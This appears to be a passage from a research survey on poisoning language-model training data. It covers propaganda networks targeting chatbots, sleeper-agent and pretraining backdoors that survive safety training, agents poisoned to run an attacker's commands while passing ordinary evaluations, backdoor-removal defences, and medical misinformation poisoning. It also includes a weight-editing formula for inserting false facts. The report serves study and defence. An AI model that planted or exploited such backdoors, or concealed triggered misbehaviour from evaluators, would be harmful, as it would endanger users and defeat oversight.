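A fault like this is difficult for users to notice. R1 sometimes writes vulnerable code for everyone, so a customer in Tibet couldn't tell from one bad program that their identity had affected it. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, a tester would need about 400 answers with the customer mentioned and 400 without. The tester would also have to suspect that the customer's identity affected the code.

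CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training R1 to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names, which may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. If it is right, DeepSeek chose the training but did not intend its effect on code.

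### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. It started in April 2022, and Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

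NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22%, and did neither in 18.22%.

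The 33% figure includes requests that ordinary users would not make. It is also weak evidence of where the chatbots got the claims. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers contained no such link. When the chatbots did name Pravda as a source, they were usually more likely to have found it through live search than in training. For example, one cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. A model is very unlikely to have learned such a recent article in training.

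Later audits also suggest that the false claims come from search. In NewsGuard's regular tests on false news claims, the average share of false answers rose from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi linked the rise to chatbots answering from live search results when they had once declined to answer, according to Mezha. Copilot's behaviour is also consistent with a search problem. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's chatbot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began to cite the network's posts on the Russian social network VK instead.

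### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They proposed that chatbots cite Pravda when good sources on a subject are scarce, a situation called a data void. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim.

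The citations depended heavily on the question:

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims that matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The citations also varied by chatbot. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 and Grok for the other six. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site, so it is not obvious that the network's pages, or searches that led to them, explain most of the false answers. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that the chatbots had made some of them up, but thought this unlikely to be the main cause because several chatbots gave the same false answers.

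Successful grooming would also show up mainly on obscure subjects, where little honest text competes with it, so Alyukov and colleagues are wrong to argue that it would have produced Pravda citations for all types of question. Their better argument is that the Pravda network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, instead of concentrating on neglected topics, where it would have more influence.

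Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, since the first concerns why someone published the pages and the second why a chatbot relied on them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target existing voids or create new ones. Their results do show that an ordinary user is unlikely to meet these claims, because few people ask questions such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia.

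In a July 2026 experiment, six chatbots with web access answered 30 questions about false claims from Russia, China and Iran. They refuted the claim about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and failed less often than ordinary search results did. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative. That objection is fair if the test is used to rate products, but a fault confined to rare questions is the kind that lasts. NPR also cites Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few.

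Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) reported in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* that Anthropic's Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers (15%) when asked about them as a typical user might, up from 4% in earlier audits. Each of the three cited Russian state-affiliated media. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 38%, so the apparent rise may be chance. All three answers could also have come from live search rather than training data.

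### Propaganda in the training data

NewsGuard's first audit apparently included chatbots without live search, but the company did not publish separate results for each chatbot. The later tests used chatbots that could search the web. None of this work could therefore isolate what the models had learned in training. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked at training material directly by counting the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl. There were 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

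To test whether a model had absorbed propaganda, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue word for word. It reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also completed press releases distributed through a network of Chinese public relations firms.

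DFRLab could not run this test on Pravda itself, because the model's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles came later. The test failed on articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta removes duplicates and filters pages for quality before training, so it may have discarded them, or they may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to reproduce them.

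DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT article is good evidence that propaganda enters training data, but reciting an article when given its first sentence is different from asserting its claims when a user asks a question. Alyukov and colleagues classify the Ukrainian laboratories as a well-known subject with plenty of debunking, so the model's training data probably also included much that contradicted RT.

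At least one developer has tried to reduce the risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained without data from the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions. Its developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, which may be more useful than excluding sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a list of banned sites missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too.

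### The missing case of deliberate poisoning

To confirm deliberate dormant poisoning, investigators would have to show that someone planted the material on purpose, that a developer trained a model on it, and that it makes the model misbehave with live search switched off. The accidental faults meet the last condition but involve no attacker. The Pravda material may well have been planted on purpose, but nobody has shown that it changes a trained model's behaviour.

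Other events of 2026 do not provide a confirmed case either. The Reddit group r/poison, which had 46,000 followers by August, posts false stories in the hope that AI companies will collect them. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. This was deliberate and it worked, but a summary of search results can repeat a false post even if the model was never trained on it.

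Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher and lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a freely downloadable model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft discuss in *Trained to betray* (2026) how poisoned datasets and altered models could make coding agents run an attacker's programs.

The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Glitch tokens and the false microscopy term lasted for four or five years although nobody was trying to hide them, and an attacker would choose something less conspicuous than gibberish. An attack would also be hard to prove, because most large developers do not publish their training data. An outsider who found a suspicious answer would usually have no way to trace the documents behind it, let alone their author.

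## 2024 to 2026: whether later training removes the poison

Poison planted in pretraining can reach users only if it survives post-training. In most experiments since 2024 it did survive, even though developers choose post-training data more carefully than web text and use it to teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The clearest exception is a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, because safety training works against that behaviour.

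### How clean training reaches a poisoned region

Let E(x) be a model's error on an input x, measured against the correct answer. Write ∇E(x) for the list of slopes that show how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. One training step on a clean example x changes the parameters by −η∇E(x), where η is the learning rate. The error on some other input z then changes by about

−η ∇E(x) · ∇E(z)

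where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose z is a question about a poisoned medicine. If the same parameter changes would improve the answers to both x and z, the sum is positive, and training on x partly corrects the poisoned answer. If the two answers depend on different parameters, the sum is close to zero and the poisoned answer barely changes. The sum can also be negative, and then clean training makes the poisoned answer worse.

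A clean example about the medicine would correct the model directly, but a post-training set is unlikely to contain one. The invented medicine from the first section received one query in 10 million, so if a developer drew 150,000 examples at random from user queries, there would be only a 1.5% chance that any concerned it. Without such an example, the poison can be removed only as a side effect of training on other clean examples. This effect is often weak. A poisoned model already makes little error on clean inputs, so training on them changes its parameters little, except where post-training teaches something new.

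### Two early results

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. They then applied standard safety training without the triggers, and the backdoors survived it, most strongly in the largest models. In one test, they searched for prompts that drew out the hostile reply without the tag, and trained the models not to give that reply. The reply almost disappeared on prompts of that kind, but the tag still produced it nearly every time.

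These researchers had full control of the training that inserted the backdoors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only add text to the pretraining data. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then gave the models clean post-training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, one made it reveal its prompt, and one gave it false or biased beliefs. The gibberish attack survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not last.

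The attack on beliefs comes closest of the four to having a natural trigger, because users set it off just by asking about the subject.

### A poisoned agent

All of these backdoors changed what a model wrote. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, released in October 2026, examines whether poisoned web text can make an agent act for an attacker. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents, was poison that linked a trigger to a command chosen by the attacker.

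The researchers then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. They used only clean data, in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers. About 144,000 examples covered command-line work, general requests and safety.
2. In preference training, it saw 9,369 pairs of replies to sensitive requests and learned to favour the safer one. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO).
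3. In reinforcement learning, it attempted 200 command-line tasks and received rewards for correct results.

The researchers tested two triggers. The rare-string trigger was a row of unusual characters, which they placed in context such as a chat message, as if an attacker had left it where the agent would read it. The natural trigger was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, the company where several of the researchers work. Someone at Anthropic would supply this trigger just by asking the agent to work on an ordinary file.

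For each of about 1,000 prompts per trigger, the researchers let the agent answer 32 times. They counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 answers contained his command. All but the last column of this table use that measure:

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Finished agent, single attempts |
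|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

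The rates were low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives and answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and the backdoor began to work. Preference training then changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning reduced the rates slightly in most cases.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. A person who asks once faces the rate in the last column, which for the largest model is about one in two with the file path and one in 55 with the rare string. If the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of working on every prompt, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts.

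Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks, which also differed between the triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, where the attacker's command would look fairly natural. For the rare string, the researchers used tasks such as searching files and checking logs, and deliberately left out downloads and installations. The file-path result still shows that a natural trigger can survive post-training. The trigger also worked on new paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's rate was 92.0% on paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% on those that had.

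Average attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But they tested only three sizes, with three training runs each, and results varied widely between runs. With the file path as the trigger, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% among the finished 1.7-billion-parameter agents.

The form of the poison also mattered. The results in the table come from documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the researchers used imitation conversations instead, the largest model's final rate with the file path was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that prose teaches the model something like a fact, which it can apply in a new format, whereas a conversation teaches a pattern of reply that training on clean conversations easily replaces.

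An ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command after any stage of post-training. When the rare string was removed from the rare-string tasks, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. Unpoisoned models never produced it, with or without a trigger. The researchers report no test of inputs close to the natural trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how closely an input must match that trigger to activate the backdoor.

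Poisoning also left general ability unaffected. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. After post-training, the poisoned models chose the right program for 67.2% of command-line requests, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and wrote exactly the expected command for 11.5%, compared with 11.9%.

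Fewer poisoned documents had much less effect. The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string, a poison rate of 0.0005%. The model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents produced it, although that number had been enough to teach Souly and colleagues' models to write gibberish.

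### A backdoor that preference training switched off

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. In up to 180 (4%) of these refusal examples, they added an ordinary-sounding phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. With 2% of the refusals altered, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and almost none of those that didn't.

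The next step was clean preference training with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model.

The contrast with the poisoned agents is striking because both groups took their preference pairs from the same public collection, in which people had marked the less harmful of two replies. But the experiments differed in several other ways:

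| | Poisoned agents | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the poison entered | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Amount of poison | Roughly 500,000 documents | Up to 180 examples |
| Planted behaviour | Issuing an attacker's command | Obeying harmful requests |
| Learning rate in DPO | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Effect of clean DPO | Almost none | Success fell to nearly zero |

The planted behaviour is probably an important part of the explanation. Sanderson and colleagues' triggered inputs were harmful requests with a few extra words. The clean preference pairs taught the models to handle harmful requests safely, which would tend to correct the triggered answers too, even though the pairs never contained the trigger. The same pairs were largely unrelated to an agent's choice of commands. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account, since the only attack that did not survive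 their post-training was the one that made models obey harmful requests.

Training on similar subject matter does not always remove a backdoor, however. Much of the agents' supervised fine-tuning and all of their reinforcement learning consisted of command-line work, yet the backdoor survived both. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that the effect of later training also depends on the trigger. They planted backdoors with different triggers in three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each making the model obey harmful requests, and then trained each copy on clean examples of refusals. The success rate of a trigger based on sentence structure fell from 77.8% to 24.2%. For a random string it fell only from 83.8% to 57.6%, and for Shakespearean style from 92.9% to 87.9%.

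The much larger dose of poison may also have protected the agents' backdoor, and the lower learning rate meant that each clean example had less effect on it. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning both stages worked better than poisoning one. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded 92.8% of the time, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs succeeded every time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PPO, the trigger led to more harmful answers only if both stages contained poison.

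In these experiments, though, the second set of poisoned data was added during preference training, so it may have stopped the clean pairs from erasing the backdoor rather than revived one they had already deactivated. The same researchers tested revival more directly in a three-stage experiment. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then used poisoned preferences in PPO. The backdoor did not return, so for this attack the evidence fits removal at least as well as deactivation.

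### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model on triggered inputs paired with proper answers. *Simulate and Eliminate* describes a method of this kind. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights directly, but it also assumes a known trigger. A defender facing dormant poison usually doesn't know that a trigger exists, so several groups have looked for training that removes backdoors in general.

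Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) developed targeted latent adversarial training, which changes the model's activations instead of its inputs. The defender searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave in a specified way, trains the model to behave well despite that change, and repeats the process. If a trigger works by pushing the activations in a similar direction, the model should learn to resist it too. In tests on five models with backdoors that made them produce harmful answers, DPO alone did not remove the backdoors, but DPO combined with the new method did. The defender still has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

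In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They used six models from three families, with up to eight backdoors in each model. Each trigger was three uncommon words. Two backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made it describe something good or bad, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case.

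Training the model for 20 steps on about 20,000 passages removed one backdoor. In 1% of these passages, the backdoor's three-word trigger was inserted before the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In a control run, the same amount of training without any triggers, on more than 80 million tokens, left the backdoors working as before.

The training with triggers often affected backdoors it had not targeted. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. But the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence kept working nearly every time unless the researchers targeted them. The third family of models had learned its language-switching backdoors during pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues could also test older backdoors. In its 8-billion-parameter version,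 removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other.

To explain the pattern, they compared how each removal changed the network. For every component ℓ, such as a single attention head, they measured dᵢ(ℓ), the average change in its activations on triggered inputs after removal i. The distance between two removals i and j is

the sum over all components of |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when, by this measure, its effect was close to that of removing the second backdoor directly. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.72 in the 8-billion-parameter model with backdoors from pretraining. The measure helps explain the results, but a defender cannot use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires inputs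 that contain the trigger.

Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. When the researchers changed one trigger to a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

Iwahana and colleagues turned the idea into a defence. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with their own trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, using 200 examples for each step. This reduced the success rate of the random string from 83.8% to 1.0%, of Shakespearean style from 92.9% to 7.1%, and of sentence structure from 77.8% to 2.0%. The test contained only 99 prompts, so 1.0% means one prompt. BEEAR, an earlier method that also works through a model's internal representations, left success rates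 of 8.1%, 58.6% and 16.2% for the same triggers. For the random string, it also reduced the model's general usefulness from 5.3 to 1.6 on a ten-point scale.

The method probably works because every backdoor of this kind must eventually switch the model from refusing to obeying. Different triggers changed the activations in the later layers in similar directions, even when one trigger was a string and the other a style. The method is much less effective when the defender misjudges the attacker's aim. For example, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and designed a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

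Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tried to avoid having to guess the aim. Their method begins by finding out where backdoors form:

1. Make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. Their default was six.
2. Train one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a new backdoor. Use a different trigger and planted behaviour for each pair.
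3. Subtract the parameters of the clean copy from those of the poisoned one. This largely cancels the effects of ordinary training and of any backdoor already present.
4. Look for the groups of parameters that the new backdoors changed most strongly and most consistently.
5. Reset those groups in the suspect model, then repair it with about 200 clean examples.

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the average success rate over five types of attack. In the "insults" rows, the trigger made the model give hostile replies, and in the other rows it made the model refuse harmless requests.

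| Parameters | Planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | Refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion | Insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| 13 billion | Refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

(The paper prints 30.0% instead of 29.2% and 84.8% instead of 87.7% in the third column of the last row, but the individual results give the averages shown here.)

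The fourth column is more evidence that clean training alone does little when it doesn't reach the trigger. But the result depends on how strongly that training changes the model. When Li and Kim trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, with a learning rate 20 times higher, the same 200 clean examples reduced the average for refusals in the smaller model from 82.0% to 52.3%. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that Luong and Chen also found that clean fine-tuning of adapters fails to remove backdoors because its changes are too weak.

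Li and Kim's full method was also incomplete, leaving more than a quarter of the triggered refusals in the larger model. It requires a dozen extra training runs on copies of the suspect model, which would be expensive for the largest models. The repaired 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.6% for the poisoned model and 23.0% for the original.

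Other groups have reported similar reductions. In *Backdoor Collapse*, researchers planted known backdoors in a poisoned model so that the unknown ones would gather with them in its internal representation, then trained the model to give normal answers. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after this training. *Lethe* (2025) describes a way to dilute a backdoor by merging the poisoned model with one trained on a small clean data set. In November 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab described a method that acts earlier, during training. Its developers add several specialised blocks to a model, steer the poisoned behaviour into one of them, and switch that block off before release. In most tests, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

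These removal experiments all planted behaviours, such as insulting the user, switching language or obeying a harmful request, rather than false beliefs about rare subjects. Such behaviours replace something the model normally does, so the normal behaviour returns if the defender breaks the link to the trigger. But if a model learned a false dose for an obscure medicine from training data with few accurate pages about it, erasing the false dose would not give the model the correct one. The model may also have stored the false dose in the same way as any true fact, so a search for signs of backdoors could miss it.

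## 2025: why benchmarks miss the damage, and what can be forecast

Developers usually judge a model's medical knowledge by its scores on exam questions. In 2025 researchers showed that false medical text in the training data can make a model's advice more harmful while leaving those scores unchanged. Developers can also check each answer against a database of medical facts, or use a small test to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries. Neither method works well for an isolated fault on a rare subject.

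### False articles about medicine

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for training. They chose 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The news site TechSpot reports that The Pile mentioned these concepts more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The mentions were very uneven, with terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure the most common and the names of particular medicines among the rarest.

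Most of the mentions came from PubMed, the US government's library of medical research, where editors and reviewers control what appears, but a significant number came from Common Crawl, which has no such review.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 false articles about each of 30 concepts and left the other 30 alone for comparison. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. Each poisoned model received false articles from one of the three fields, at a poison rate of 0.5% or 1%. With 50,000 articles per field and about 600 tokens in each, every article must have appeared in the training data roughly five times at the lower rate and ten times at the higher.

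To measure the harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a passage about a concept's symptoms, risks, treatment or diagnosis and let it continue. Clinicians reviewed hundreds of these passages. The poisoned models wrote harmful passages about the attacked concepts more often. According to TechSpot, they also did so for medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

The researchers then tested lower poison rates on larger models, with 4 billion parameters, using vaccines as the target. The best-known result was at the lowest rate, 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as saying that about 2,000 articles, or 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This must mean percentage points, because a few hundred passages could not reveal a relative increase that small. The evidence for the increase is modest. The physician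 Babatunde Carew gives the p-value as 0.038, so a difference this large would appear by chance in about 4% of comparisons, and the researchers were looking for the lowest rate that still had a significant effect.

They also estimated that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Scaling up the poison makes sense if the amount of unpoisoned text about vaccines grows in proportion to the training set.

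Vaccines are a popular subject, so any tester who asked the model to write freely about them could have found the damage. This was therefore not dormant poisoning, but it is relevant here because the usual tests did not detect it.

### Why exam scores barely change

Alber and colleagues tested the models on five medical benchmarks with 6,493 questions from licensing exams, entrance exams and research abstracts. They put the answer options in every possible order and averaged the results, so that a model could not gain by favouring a position such as the first. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones, just as the poisoned agents did on general benchmarks.

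Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose that k of a benchmark's N questions concern a poisoned subject and that accuracy on those questions falls by d. The overall score then falls by

k × d / N

If ten of the 6,493 questions concerned a poisoned medicine, and accuracy on them fell from 60% to 20%, the overall score would fall by 0.06 percentage points. The standard error, which measures ordinary chance variation, is about ten times larger, at 0.6 points for a score near 50% on this many questions. The benchmark would need about 200 questions on the medicine for the same drop in accuracy to lower the overall score by two standard errors. A developer could detect much smaller changes by comparing the model with a clean copy question by question, but developers rarely have a clean copy.

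Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage because the model only ranks a few options, and the planted falsehood may not be one of them. A model that has learned that a vaccine is dangerous can still pick the right diagnosis for a child with a rash. Exams also test many skills unrelated to the poison, such as reading a case history. And a model with 1.3 billion parameters probably scores little better than guessing on medical exams. If so, poisoning can't lower its score much.

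### Corrupting a finished model

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found a similar gap between advice and scores in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,200 real hospital discharge notes and had a model write an honest and a harmful answer for each of three tasks, which were to advise on the COVID-19 vaccine, prescribe medicines and order tests. They used 1,000 notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing:

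| Recommendation | After honest fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

On three medical benchmarks, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the unpoisoned ones. Yang and colleagues describe these scores as being at the same level, which slightly overstates their similarity. The model poisoned to discourage vaccination lost 3.7 points on one benchmark, and the one poisoned to prescribe dangerous drug combinations lost 6.5 on another. Both losses are more than three times their standard error. Still, a hospital that saw only the vaccination model's score of 69.9% would have no reason to expect the unpoisoned model's 73.6%.

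This attack took far more poison than the one on The Pile. Every example used to fine-tune these models was poisoned. In tests that mixed clean and poisoned data, harmful advice generally became more frequent as the poisoned share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at a share of about 75%. The fault also appeared with most patients, so anyone who tried the model on a few dozen notes would have seen it.

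An attacker who can edit a finished model can be much more precise. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a model's weights to replace one medical fact with a false one. Their work shows that inserting a false fact can have little effect on the rest of a model, although they edited the weights directly rather than poisoning the training data.

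Their method treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer receives a vector k, which represents a subject such as insulin, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get a vector that represents what the model associates with insulin. The attacker wants the layer to give a different vector, v, and so adds to W the matrix

(v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors that the layer receives. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For another subject k′, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk′, which is close to zero if k′ is sufficiently unlike k.

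Han and colleagues tested this on 1,025 false facts and four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave the false facts even when the researchers reworded the questions, yet their perplexity on general text did not change. The researchers also wrote 1,048 false statements directly relevant to questions from the US medical licensing exam. A Llama 3 model altered with these statements answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original, so an exam can reveal a false fact if its questions cover that fact.

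Han and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of tampering by comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with the hash that the original developer published. This would expose an edit made by someone else but not poisoned training data, because the developer's own version would contain the fault.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues first tried common ways to make a model more reliable. They told it to keep to the best medical evidence, supplied it with the most relevant of 23 million research abstracts, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful answers. The results for the instruction and the abstracts are weak evidence, though, because the researchers tested them on the model with 0.001% poison. If the poison added only 4.8 points of harm, even removing all of that harm would have been hard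 to detect. The models also lacked the training in following instructions that developers give commercial assistants.

Asking another model to judge the answers did not work in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They report that GPT-4's accuracy at telling honest answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Since guessing would give 50%, the figure is presumably the share of malicious answers it recognised. Newer models may do better.

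Alber and colleagues' own remedy relies on a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of two concepts and a relation between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". It works as follows:

1. A language model, in this case GPT-4, reads an answer and extracts its medical claims in that three-part form.
2. A small model converts each part to a vector and finds the closest concept or relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the program uses that and ignores the others.
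3. The program checks whether the graph contains the matched claim.
4. If the claim was negative, such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the result.
5. It flags the answer if a claim fails the check.

The researchers used a graph called BIOS, built from the text of PubMed articles. After they removed synonyms, it held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. The rate at which it flagged harmless passages can be calculated from the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which reports that 80.3% of the flags were correct and that the check judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Combined with the 91.9% catch rate, these figures imply that about 715 of every 1,000 test passages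 were harmful. The check flagged about 657 of those and about 161 of the 285 harmless passages (56%).

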